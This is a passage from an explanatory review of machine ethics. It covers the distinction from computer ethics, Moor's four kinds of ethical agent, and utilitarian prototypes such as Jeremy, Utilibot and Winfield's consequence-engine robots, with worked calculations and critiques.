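# Machine ethics: implementing action-based ethical theories in prototype systems

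## How machine ethics differs from computer ethics

Machine ethics is a field in which philosophers and computer scientists try to make a machine's own behaviour towards people and other machines ethically acceptable. Computer ethics is the study of how people should design, use and regulate computers. Its familiar topics are hacking, software ownership and privacy, and in all of them a human does the ethical reasoning. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, and their colleague Chris Armen drew this contrast in two papers from 2004 and 2005 and supported it with small working programs. These included Jeremy, which adds up pleasure and displeasure, and W.D., which weighs duties against one another, named after the philosophers Jeremy Bentham and W. D. Ross.

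The case for a field separate from computer ethics rests on autonomy, here meaning only that a machine works for long stretches without anyone steering it. In *Machine Ethics*, a collection they edited in 2011, Anderson and Anderson compare an ordinary vacuum cleaner with a Roomba, which finds its own way around a room. Ethical guidance for the user is enough for the ordinary vacuum cleaner, but not for the Roomba, because nobody steers it and supervising its every move would remove the benefit of owning it. A household vacuum cleaner can do little harm, but the same reasoning applies to machines that look after patients.

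### One robot, two sets of questions

Anderson and Anderson describe a demonstration video of a small mobile robot for elderly people that does little more than set and give reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, gets her to show the empty pillbox, and then lectures her on how important the medicine is. A relative watches this over the internet, and nothing in the video suggests that the woman knows. The robot also promises to remind her when her favourite programme is on. When the robot reminds her, she has guests and sends it away, and it replies that she doesn't love it any more.

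Someone working in computer ethics might ask several questions about this robot. Did the woman agree to the camera? If the robot fails to remind her and she misses a dose, who is liable: the manufacturer, the care provider or the relative who bought it? Should anyone give people who may be lonely or confused a machine that acts as though it could love and be loved? People have to answer these questions, which don't need to be represented in the robot's software.

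If the woman refuses the medicine, the robot has to decide whether to drop the subject, ask again in an hour or tell a nurse. The right choice depends on what the drug is for, how much harm a missed dose would do, and whether she understands what she is refusing. Letting her decide respects her autonomy but may allow her to come to harm. Calling the nurse may protect her, but it treats a competent adult like a child (the Andersons make roughly this complaint about the lecture in the video). Keeping the promise about the television programme could also conflict with something more urgent. These are questions for machine ethics because the machine has to answer them as they arise.

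The border between the fields is less clear than the example suggests. An engineer might program the robot with a fixed rule to call a nurse after two refusals of a heart drug. Susan Leigh Anderson's 2005 paper *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* assigns this to computer ethics, because the engineer is following an ethical principle and the machine is only constrained by a limit. In her account, machine ethics begins when the machine itself has a principle, or has examples and a learning procedure for extracting one, and uses that principle to guide its actions. One sign of this, she proposes, is that the machine can make a judgement in a dilemma it has not encountered before.

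She draws the line more strictly than the definition of the field requires. A robot with a well-chosen fixed rule may behave acceptably even if its designer did the ethical reasoning, and other writers count this as a weak form of machine ethics. But the strict version does explain the purpose of the prototypes. Their builders wanted a program that works out an answer, which is much harder to build than one that stores an answer somebody has already chosen.

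The founding definition also includes behaviour towards other machines, which the early prototypes hardly address because they all deal with the treatment of people. If a reminder robot sends an automatic pill dispenser a false report of the doses taken, the patient suffers, and the robot's duties towards the patient are enough to make that wrong. Whether the robot could owe the dispenser anything for the dispenser's own sake is a much harder question. Anderson points out that before a machine can follow ethical principles itself, it must at least be settled whether the machine counts morally or should always defer to those who do. A program that only advises people on how to treat other people doesn't require an answer to this, which is one of her reasons for building advisers first.

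### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Most of the field describes these differences using vocabulary from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he sorts agents by the role ethics plays in their actions.

An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as jockeys. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Examples are a cash machine that gives out the right amount and an aircraft system that warns the pilot of approaching ground. An agent can also be implicitly unethical. Moor's example is a computer that a virus has made send spam. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes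 ethical information about many kinds of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent does this too, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

The medicine case illustrates all four kinds of agent. A kitchen timer that goes off at eight is an ethical impact agent, and the robot with the two-refusals rule is an implicit ethical agent. A robot that compares the harm of a missed dose with the patient's right to decide would be an explicit ethical agent, and the nurse is a full ethical agent.

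Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit agents, because he thought building only implicit ones was too modest a goal and building full ones too ambitious. He held that one machine can belong to several classes, and in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) grants that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A neural network trained on examples of good conduct is hard to classify, because nobody wrote its responses by hand, yet it may contain no identifiable principle.

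One reason the Andersons wanted explicit agents is that people will question how a machine treated a family member. An explicit agent can answer by citing the principle it applied, in language they can follow and dispute. An implicit agent may have done the right thing but be unable to justify it. Moor reached a similar view when considering how to test robots. He argued that because people often disagree about the right answer, the quality of a robot's justifications is probably better evidence of its competence than how often it matches human verdicts.

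The other reason to give a machine an ethical principle is that the principle can guide it in cases nobody foresaw. Anderson and Anderson note that even a cash machine raises ethical problems, such as protecting the customer's privacy and keeping money from the wrong person. Its designers can list nearly everything it might do and add a safeguard for each action, but the designers of a care robot cannot list every reason a patient might give for refusing a pill. A principle still applies to unlisted reasons, though it may not give a good answer.

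Bruce McLaren and some others in the field are uneasy about machines making ethical decisions at all. McLaren built programs for ethical dilemmas, but he designed his advisory program to set out the ethical dimensions of a case and leave the decision to the user. Researchers also disagree about whether a machine could be a full moral agent, and those building explicit ethical agents tried to do so without settling that question.

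### The ethical theories

An explicit ethical agent needs an ethical theory to reason from. Philosophers usually divide these theories into consequentialist ones, which judge an action by its results, and deontological ones, which judge it at least partly by something else, such as a rule, a right or a promise.

Utilitarianism is the best-known consequentialist theory. The first version the Andersons programmed was hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally. In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), the computer scientist James Gips wrote the general form of consequentialist theories as a weighted sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the amount of good that comes to person i and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. An egoist gives themselves a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, an altruist gives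 themselves 0 and everyone else a positive weight, and a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight.

Immanuel Kant's ethics is the standard deontological theory. Kant called the rule a person acts on a maxim, and held that one should act only on maxims one could also will as universal laws. Making a promise one intends to break fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe such promises. In another version of the principle, Kant forbade treating any person merely as a means.

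W. D. Ross, writing in 1930, thought that no single principle could be enough. He listed seven prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them in a given case: fidelity (keeping promises), reparation for wrongs done, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (not doing harm) and self-improvement. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, give an example in which these duties conflict. A person has promised to clear her elderly parents' gutters today, but a friend whose car has broken down asks her to return a favour. Fidelity favours the parents, gratitude favours the friend, and beneficence supports both. Ross advised relying on intuition in such conflicts.

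Followers of virtue ethics, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, ask instead what sort of person to be. They expect right actions to follow from a character that is wise, courageous, temperate and just. Aristotle thought that people acquire moral virtues by practice, as one becomes brave by doing brave things.

### Why theories of action, and what they have to satisfy

The Andersons and Armen set virtue ethics aside and chose among action-based theories, which are theories about which actions are right. They were concerned only with what machines do, so questions about a machine's nature or character seemed irrelevant to them. They also preferred action-based theories for programming, because these include one or more principles from which to derive a choice, while an instruction like "be temperate" doesn't provide one. Anderson adds that anyone who wanted to make a virtue theory precise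 would have to spell out the virtues as actions anyway.

People will judge the robot by its actions, which is a good reason to express the standard in terms of actions, but programming in that standard may not be the best way to produce those actions. Gips had already remarked that Aristotle's view of virtue, as something acquired through training and not through the teaching of theory, suits AI in which networks learn from examples. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Stenseke develops a framework for artificial moral cognition based on virtue ethics. Action-based theories were therefore a reasonable choice for programmers in 2004 who wanted a rule they could write down, but other designers could choose differently.

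Choosing the family still leaves the choice of theory. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, name four qualities that a good action-based theory should have:

- Consistency. The theory must not make one action, in one set of circumstances, both right and wrong. A robot can do nothing with a theory on which calling the nurse is at once its duty and forbidden.
- Completeness. The theory must tell the agent how to act in any ethical dilemma in which it might find itself, the odd refusals included.
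- Practicality. The agent must be able to follow it. For a robot that means working from information it can actually get, before the moment for acting has passed.
- Agreement with intuition. The actions that the theory requires and forbids should match the intuitions of expert ethicists.

Anderson and colleagues argue that hedonistic act utilitarianism passes the first three tests, since it is consistent and complete and a programmer can make it practical. It fails the fourth because it would permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones, which most ethicists think wrong. Ross's duties are plausible to almost everyone, but with only intuition to settle conflicts between them, his theory can fail all four tests. One duty may favour an action that another condemns, leaving the agent with no single answer, and people can rationalise whatever they wanted to do by declaring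 the convenient duty the strongest. The Andersons concluded that the ideal theory would have several duties, like Ross's, plus a procedure for deciding between them.

The requirements of completeness and agreement with expert consensus can conflict, because a complete theory gives a verdict even where ethicists disagree and there is no consensus to match. Anderson recognized this and relaxed the completeness requirement. She argued that a program cannot be more complete than accepted ethical theory is, and that designers should leave grey areas alone. She would not give up consistency, which she considered essential to being rational. Anderson and Anderson would therefore keep machines out of activities where ethicists have reached no consensus, even if that means people cannot use the machines as they would like.

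The fourth requirement has also drawn criticism. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, criticize the Andersons' approach for relying on intuitions, which can conflict, and propose deriving principles from the formal coherence of an agent's reasons. The worry is fair, because a theory that only has to match the experts can be no better than they are. But the utilitarian example shows why the Andersons wanted some outside check, since a coherent theory can still recommend something that nearly everyone finds appalling.

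### From Asimov's laws to the 2005 symposium

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots show that explicit ethical agents do not necessarily have good principles, although people new to machine ethics often say that he has already solved the problem. In a 1942 short story, the science fiction writer gave his robots three laws. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm; it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. The robots are explicit ethical agents in Moor's classification because they consult principles before they act.

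Asimov's laws give the wrong result in the medicine case. If the drug prevents harm, a robot that lets the patient skip it allows harm through inaction, which the first law forbids. The robot must obey her order to leave her alone only if doing so doesn't conflict with the first law, so her refusal never counts, however well she understands the consequences. Moor notes that a robot that took the first law literally might also have to roam the world preventing harm, or obstruct its owner's plans because most plans carry some risk. The fault lies in the strict ranking of the laws, which Susan Leigh Anderson calls the most significant objection from her and her husband's perspective in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They agree with Ross that every duty can sometimes be overridden, which a strict hierarchy rules out for its top duty.

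Anderson had begun with a different argument, drawn from Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man", in which bullies order a gifted robot called Andrew to take off his clothes and then to dismantle himself. He has to obey, and he cannot defend himself without risking injury to them. Anderson reasons that if a robot like Andrew has moral standing, laws that make him a slave are immoral. If he has none, she argues that the laws are still a mistake, borrowing from Kant, who held that people who are cruel to animals become hard in their dealings with other people. People allowed to abuse something so like a human being would become hard in the same way. She concedes that this second argument is stronger the more closely the machine resembles a person, which means that it has little force for a wheeled robot that gives pill reminders, whereas the objection to the ranking applies to any machine.

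Gips had dismissed the three laws in 1991 as "laws for slaves", in a paper for a workshop in Florida on human and machine cognition. He asked what it would take to build a robot on consequentialist, deontological and virtue theories. Consequentialism looked the most scientific to him, but he saw no good way of measuring well-being so that one person's could be added to another's. Rule-based systems seemed more promising, apart from the old problem of conflicting rules. He contrasted this work with the "traditional" subject of computers and ethics, which covers the ethics of building and using computer systems, so the distinction between the two fields is older than the name machine ethics. His paper was openly speculative and came without a program. In another paper at the same workshop, Jack Adams-Webber and Ken Ford described the first working system of the kind that Gips had heard of,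 based on psychological research into ethics.

In 2004 the Andersons and Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop of AAAI, the American society for artificial intelligence research. Michael Anderson recalled in the 2021 interview that most people then regarded the idea as science fiction. The team therefore kept its aims modest. It wanted to show that a machine need not be very advanced for its behaviour to raise ethical concerns, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what an autonomous system does. The Andersons' project site, Machine Ethics, lists Jeremy as their first project, dated 2004.

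The following autumn AAAI held a symposium on the subject, and the field took on roughly its present shape. The contents list (AAAI, 2005) has nineteen papers, including the Andersons' and Armen's account of implementing two action-based theories, a plan for a utilitarian household robot, a Kantian proposal, a paper on deontic logic (formal logic with operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden) and one on what statistics could do for ethics. Several contributors doubted that machines could be ethical in any full sense.

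One of the symposium papers, by Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit, distinguished top-down from bottom-up design. A top-down designer starts with an ethical theory and devises a procedure to implement it. A bottom-up designer has the machine learn its standards from cases or experience, much as a child learns good behaviour before hearing of any ethical theory. The top-down designer has to find a theory worth following and make it precise enough to run, while the bottom-up designer may produce a machine that behaves well for reasons nobody can identify by inspecting it. Michael Anderson raises this second problem in the 2021 interview, where he says that deep learning systems emerge as black boxes from unvetted data and that he finds it hard to see how anyone could guarantee their behaviour.

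Jeremy is about as top-down as a program can be. W.D. takes its list of duties from Ross but learns from cases how to balance them, so it is partly top-down and partly bottom-up.

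## Machines that calculate the best outcome

The Andersons and Armen programmed hedonistic act utilitarianism first because Jeremy Bentham, one of the theory's founders, had described it as "moral arithmetic". Their program, Jeremy, does this arithmetic with deliberately rough inputs.

### Jeremy's arithmetic

A user of Jeremy enters a description of an action and the name of a person it affects. The user then estimates how the action would feel to that person (very pleasurable, somewhat pleasurable, neither, somewhat displeasurable or very displeasurable) and how likely that feeling is (very likely, somewhat likely or not very likely). The user repeats this for each person and each action. According to Anderson and colleagues, the program converts the five feelings to 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 and the three likelihoods to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. It multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up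 the products for each action, and displays the action with the highest total. If several actions tie, it displays them all, because they are equally right under this theory.

Suppose the woman who promised to clear her parents' gutters asks Jeremy whether to keep the promise or help the friend whose car has broken down. She might make these entries:

| Person | Clear the gutters | Help the friend |
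|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Father | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 |
| Friend | −1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Herself | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 × 0.8 = 0 |
| Total | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Jeremy's answer is to help the friend. The input screen has no place for the promise, which counts only through her parents' disappointment. The result is also sensitive to small changes in her estimates. If she decides that her mother is very likely to be disappointed, rather than somewhat likely, the total for helping the friend drops to 0.3 and the two actions tie. If she decides the same about her father, it drops to 0 and the gutters have the higher total.

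Bentham also cared about how long a pleasure lasts, and Jeremy's screen doesn't ask about that. A fuller version of the calculation, which *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) takes from the team's 2004 paper, multiplies three numbers for each person affected and adds up the results:

total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability)

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives this as Jeremy's formula, but the builders' description of the input screen mentions only the amount of pleasure and its likelihood.

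Leaving out duration can change Jeremy's recommendation. Someone with a toothache can go to the dentist, which is very unpleasant for an hour, or put up with a dull ache for ten days. If both experiences are very likely, Jeremy scores the dentist at −1.6 and the ache at −0.8, so it recommends the ache. Multiplying by duration in days changes the scores to about −0.07 for the dentist and −8 for the ache. A user could avoid the problem by rating each experience as a whole, but would then be doing the multiplication that the program was supposed to do.

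### Five people against one

Now suppose that five colleagues are planning a prank that will humiliate a sixth. Each of the five would very likely find it very pleasurable, and the sixth would very likely find it very displeasurable. If leaving him alone makes no difference to anyone, its total is 0. The total for the prank is:

5 × (2 × 0.8) + (−2 × 0.8) = 8 − 1.6 = 6.4

Jeremy therefore recommends the prank, and would do so even with only two pranksters, since 3.2 − 1.6 is still positive. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* uses the example of humiliating one person for everyone else's pleasure to show that a pleasurable outcome can be unfair.

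If the five would enjoy seeing the sixth person dead, the sum stays the same. The lowest entry is −2, so a user of Jeremy cannot score being killed any lower than being badly embarrassed. Death is also hard for a hedonist to score, because a painless death involves no displeasure. What is lost is the pleasure the person would otherwise have had, and without an entry for duration, the most a user can enter for the rest of somebody's life is 2.

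A longer scale would fix part of this. If death counted as −1,000, killing the sixth person for fun would score −792 and Jeremy would reject it. But in the case that Anderson and colleagues used against the theory, either choice puts lives at risk. Letting five people die would score 5 × −1,000 × 0.8 = −4,000, while killing one person to save them would score −800. Jeremy would recommend the killing because of the theory itself, not the scale.

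Gips also considered changing the weights in his sum over persons, noting that one reply to complaints about injustice is to give more weight to people who are currently worse off. In the prank, the victim's displeasure would have to count more than five times as much as anyone else's pleasure to make the total negative. With fifty people laughing, it would have to count more than fifty times as much. A higher weight raises the number of people who must benefit before the total favors sacrificing someone, but a large enough crowd can always outweigh the victim, whereas people usually think a right protects someone no matter how many others would benefit from violating it.

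Grau (2009), in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, applies this objection to robots. His example is a utilitarian doctor who kills one healthy but lonely and unhappy person and uses the organs to save five others, who will enjoy life more. Grau explains what is wrong with this using a point from the political philosopher John Rawls, that utilitarianism extends to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person. A person can reasonably accept a bad hour at the dentist in exchange for ten days without toothache, because the same person gets the pain and the relief, but the doctor's victim gets nothing in return.

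A utilitarian can reply that the sum leaves out other patients, who would be afraid of hospitals if doctors did this. Their fear does belong in the total, but this reply makes the wrongness of the killing depend on whether anyone finds out. John Stuart Mill tried at length to derive justice from utility, but Anderson and colleagues report that most ethicists remain unconvinced.

Grau separates the complaint about victims from Bernard Williams's objection on behalf of the person acting. Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man first has to check that impartial morality permits him to prefer his wife, he has had "one thought too many". The objection is that a theory demanding such checks cuts people off from the attachments that make their lives their own. Grau thinks this is powerful against utilitarian humans but weak against utilitarian robots, because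 designers can build a robot without such attachments. The complaint about victims still applies, since building the robot that way does nothing for the people it sacrifices. He concludes that robots should not act as utilitarians towards humans, and that a utilitarian machine would be a poor adviser for humans whose actions affect other humans. Jeremy was built to be such an adviser.

He sees a use for the theory only among robots that could feel but had no individual identity. They might reasonably treat one another on utilitarian lines, much as some philosophers accept trade-offs between animals that they would reject between people. No such robots exist, so for now this is a suggestion about how to design them.

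### What a machine could do better

Anderson and colleagues thought that a machine could follow hedonistic act utilitarianism at least as well as a person given the same data, and perhaps better. People tend to estimate, while a program does the arithmetic strictly, can be impartial, and can go through every possible action. Gips added that a robot could be a consistent utilitarian, which few people can manage because they would have to ask before every restaurant meal whether the money should feed starving children instead.

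The builders claimed these advantages for an ideal version of Jeremy. In the real version, the user supplies everything except the arithmetic. A woman who would rather see her friend can rate the friend's pleasure a little higher. She can also leave out somebody who would object, which in Gips's terms gives that person a weight of zero. Gips asked whether fetuses, whales and robots should count as persons, and in Jeremy the user decides this by choosing whose names to enter. The program also compares only the actions the user has thought of.

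The measurement problem that Gips raised remains even when users answer honestly. Jeremy counts a very pleasurable experience as equal to exactly two somewhat pleasurable ones, and it uses the same ratio for everyone. Its likelihoods are just as crude. A user worried about a one-in-a-million accident has to enter "not very likely", which Jeremy treats as a one-in-five chance.

Foreseeing consequences is harder still, and there is some disagreement about how much the theory requires. Rosenqvist (2020), in *Hedonistic Act Utilitarianism*, defines a right act as one that actually produces at least as much pleasure minus pain as any alternative available to the agent. The Andersons and Armen wrote "likely" into their definition, so an agent who gives a friend a well-chosen present acts rightly even if the friend turns out to be allergic to it. Under Rosenqvist's definition, the same present was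 a mistake, though perhaps an excusable one.

In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) recommends that a utilitarian robot use decision theory to choose its actions. For each action, the robot multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total, called its expected value. Cloos also answers two objections to utilitarian machines. The first is that an agent would seem to need to know the future if rightness depends on actual results. The second is that no computer could work out all the consequences of all actions for all people for all time. He replies that both objections confuse a standard with a method, since utilitarianism can define what makes an action right while the agent uses something else to choose.

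This is a good answer to the demand for omniscience. It helps less with the amount of computation, because the designer must still decide how far ahead the robot looks and which people it leaves out, and an excluded effect might have reversed the result. Satisficing utilitarians recommend settling for a good enough total, which shortens the search for an action but leaves each prediction as difficult as before.

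Gips had written that a consequentialist robot would need ways to describe the situation, generate possible actions, predict the results of each, and score those results. Only the scoring is specifically ethical. Jeremy does part of the scoring and leaves the rest to its user, who can be expected to recognize reactions such as a parent's disappointment. A robot that acts by itself has to do all four tasks.

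### Utilibot, a robot that would watch over health

Cloos described the Utilibot, the utilitarian household robot planned at the 2005 symposium, in some detail but did not build it. He reasoned that homes are already dangerous, with 12 million nonfatal accidental injuries a year in the United States, and that a robot that mops floors and makes tea could easily add to them. Engineers were already building fixed precautions, such as duplicate sensors and limits on movement, into a home-help robot called Care-O-bot. Cloos thought that any fixed set of precautions would become inadequate for a robot able to learn new tasks, and that such a robot should be able to work out for itself how its actions would affect people's safety.

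The roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that robots could not obey Asimov's laws because nobody could build one with the perceptual subtlety to recognise "harm". Cloos proposed to replace harm with things a robot can measure. The person would wear a wireless monitor that sends the robot heart readings, blood pressure, temperature, breathing and blood oxygen. Software called Wellnet would turn these into decisions, using four modules:

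- The User Network estimates the person's state of health. It links causes and symptoms by probabilities and updates them as readings arrive, so that high blood pressure, an earlier stroke, numbness and a changed heart trace together raise the estimated probability of a stroke.
- The Environment Network does the same for hazards in the home. It includes a map of where dangerous products are and where accidents are likely, such as a fall in the kitchen when the floor is wet.
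- The Decision Network combines both with the tasks the robot could perform and attaches a value to each possible outcome.
- The Wellnet Planner looks for the best course of action over many steps. It treats the problem as a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads with known probabilities to a new state and each state carries a reward, and it computes which action to take in every state.

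The values run from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal vital signs. A body temperature of 108°F or more counts as death, and 104°F might get −800. The rewards steer the robot towards or away from particular states. If the person is having a stroke, finding the phone earns a large reward and every other state a large penalty, so the robot doesn't take the scenic route. Spraying cleaner near food on the worktop earns a penalty because somebody may eat the food. (Rewards also drive reinforcement learning, and *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) compares agents trained in that way with hedonistic act utilitarians.)

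Mopping the kitchen floor is an example of how the parts would work together. The robot uses the person's habits and calendar to estimate when they are least likely to cross the kitchen while the floor dries. If it cannot tell, it asks whether they will need the kitchen in the next twenty minutes.

Utilibot's scale does distinguish death from lesser harms. Cloos also avoided some of the arbitrariness of Jeremy's numbers by measuring health instead of pleasure, since medicine defines normal blood pressure but "somewhat pleasurable" is a matter of opinion. His first version, however, would watch over only one person, so it would never have to add one person's good to another's, the step that makes utilitarianism distinctive and causes its trouble with rights. He left pleasure and pain, measured by questionnaire, to a second version, and a second person to a third. If that third version added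 up scores of the kind he gives for the first, two people with a temperature of 104°F would total −1,600, a worse score than one death.

The proposal also shows how much a robot of this kind would have to know. Cloos recommends giving aspirin for strokes and calls this a non-threatening emergency action. But bleeding causes some strokes, and aspirin can make the bleeding worse. Doctors need a brain scan to tell which kind of stroke a patient has. Utilibot could calculate perfectly and still harm the patient because one probability was missing.

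### Consequence engines

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, took a more direct route to prediction by putting a simulator, which he calls a consequence engine, in the robot's control system. In Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot*, he says that starting with consequences is practical because a robot can estimate them. The article also quotes a philosophical defence of this choice, which is that almost any plausible moral theory gives consequences some importance. A robot that considers them is therefore taking account of one real moral consideration, even if nobody can claim that it chooses the right action all things considered.

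*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes how the engine works. A tracking system reports where everything is. For each possible next action in turn, the engine simulates the robot and anyone else in the area. An evaluator scores the danger to each of them from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A separate layer of rules uses the scores to decide which actions to allow, and passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller. The controller can run without the engine, which works alongside it and only changes which actions it selects.

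Their worked example has a robot and a person who is walking towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | They collide at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

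Under this rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. In this case, it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into them.

Minimizing total danger would have led to the same choice, since the collision totals 8 and the next best options total 10. But the rule isn't utilitarian, because it ignores the danger to the robot whenever the robot's actions make any difference to the person. It would send the robot into the hole to spare the person a bruise. This may be right for a robot that feels nothing, and a hedonist would agree that such a robot has no pleasure to count. The engine predicts outcomes, and the designer can apply any rule to those predictions.

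Winfield and colleagues tested this with e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 220 by 180 cm with a virtual hole 60 cm square. Robot A had the consequence engine, and robot H stood in for the human. Robot H drove forward and used infrared sensors to avoid collisions, but it could not detect the hole. Every half second, A's engine simulated the next 10 seconds for each of about 30 possible destinations on a grid around the hole and the goal. This was possible because the simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time.

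There were now too many options for the team to write the scores by hand, as in the table. Instead, a formula gave better scores to points nearer A's goal. When the simulation showed H in danger, a second, stronger formula favoured points nearer H. The rule layer then took account of the estimated danger to every robot.

In the first trial A was alone, and its direct path to the goal ran through the hole. It went round the hole every time. In the second trial H was also present and heading for the hole. A left its path, got in H's way and triggered H's collision avoidance, which turned H aside. A then carried on to its goal. This worked in every run, though Winfield and colleagues don't report how many runs they did.

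The result is a proof of principle in a very simple world. An overhead camera system tracked the robots, and the simulator ran on a laptop because the e-puck was too small to run it. The programmers had put the hole in the simulated world in advance, so A could not have coped with a new one. The engine also predicted that H would keep going in a straight line. H strayed slightly, but A made a new prediction every half second, and the error shrank as the robots got closer to each other.

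### Two robots in danger

The third trial added another stand-in for a human, H2. H and H2 started at the same distance from the hole and headed towards it, and A could not easily reach both in time. Over 33 runs, A saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. It saved neither in the remaining runs, roughly two in five. In one of these, the recorded positions show that A detected the danger to both but failed to choose one in time, then turned back towards its goal.

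The successes came from random variation in where and when the robots started. In some runs, this led the engine to register danger to one robot first, and A set off towards it. If A had time left afterwards, it sometimes reached the other robot too.

Jeremy would have reported this situation as a tie and left the choice to the user, which does no harm on a screen. But a moving robot that recalculates twice a second and keeps no record of its last answer can change direction with each recalculation when two options are nearly tied, which is worse than sticking to either one. Winfield and colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but decided not to because they thought such a rule should have an ethical basis, not an engineering one. That seems right for a rule that prefers, say, the younger person. It is less convincing for a rule that makes the robot toss a coin and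 stick to the result, which favours nobody and would very probably have saved more robots.

### An ethical layer with orders to follow

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to NAOs, which are small humanoid robots, and added orders from the human. They start with the usual three layers of robot software, in which the first sets goals, the second turns goals into tasks and the third turns tasks into movements. On top of these they put an Ethical Layer that checks proposed behaviour before the robot carries it out. Its Simulation Module predicts what each option would lead to for the robot and the human, and its Evaluation Module reduces the predictions to a single number. One reason they give for keeping the layer separate is that engineers can inspect and test it independently.

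The arena was 3 by 2.5 m and contained two small tables, A and B, one of which the experimenters designated dangerous. One NAO, the H-robot, played the human. The other, the A-robot, had the Ethical Layer and could walk more than twice as fast. It used the direction of the H-robot's gaze to infer where the H-robot was going. About once a second it compared up to five destinations: the two tables and three points along the H-robot's expected path. It dropped any point it could not reach before the H-robot did. Both robots stopped when they came within half a metre of each other, so the A-robot could protect the H-robot by standing in its way.

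The safety score for each robot depends on its predicted final distance d, in metres, from the dangerous table:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This is close to 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 cm and 0.92 at half a metre. An order adds a second score, which is 1 if the A-robot obeys, −1 if it disobeys and 0 if there was no order. The Evaluation Module combines them as follows:

- If the H-robot's safety is above 0.75, the option's value is the A-robot's own safety plus 0.75 times the order score.
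- If the H-robot's safety is 0.75 or less, the option's value is just the H-robot's safety.

Vanderelst and Winfield aimed to reproduce Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They wanted a familiar standard that is explicitly about robots, so that anyone could see whether the behaviour matched it. They did not endorse the laws as ethics.

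They ran four experiments with the same code and plotted five trials of each. In the first, the A-robot's default goal was the dangerous table, and the H-robot stood still and gave no order. The A-robot went to the safe table instead. In the second, the H-robot ordered it to the dangerous table, and it went, because obeying is worth about 0.08 + 0.75 = 0.83 and walking to the safe table about 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

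In the third experiment, the H-robot walked towards the dangerous table. The A-robot intercepted it, coming closer to the danger than the H-robot did, and then continued to its own goal. The fourth experiment was the same except that the H-robot had first ordered the A-robot to go to the other table. The A-robot disobeyed until it had blocked the H-robot's path, then carried out the order.

The behaviour matched the laws in all four experiments, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the laws keep their ranking. Suppose the A-robot can either obey an order and let the H-robot end up 25 cm from the danger, or disobey and keep the H-robot well away. The formula gives obeying a score of 0.5, which is the H-robot's safety score, and disobeying 0.25 at most. The A-robot would therefore obey and leave the H-robot in moderate danger, which the first law forbids. This problem could not appear in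 the experiments, because the H-robot either stood still out of danger or headed straight for the dangerous table, where its safety score is nearly zero.

This fault is in one line of a demonstration, and a programmer could correct it. But the line matters because the Evaluation Module determines which ethical rules the robot follows, and a small change there would be enough to make the same robot work against the person it protects. The demonstration has only two tables and one stand-in for a human, so a designer can check nearly every case by hand, yet the ranking still failed in a case that nobody tried.

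Vanderelst and Winfield expect the model of the human to be the hardest part to improve. They point out that it only needs to be as detailed as the robot's job requires, and that such models already exist for narrow tasks. One shop robot predicts when a customer would welcome an approach, and a nursing robot called RIBA estimates how comfortable patients are while it lifts them out of bed. The A-robot's model is far simpler, representing a human who walks in a straight line, stops for obstacles, is safer the further they are from the dangerous table, and prefers the robot to obey their orders. It cannot represent someone who knows about the danger and has a good reason to go there anyway, so the A-robot would block that person's path too.

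## Learning how to weigh conflicting duties

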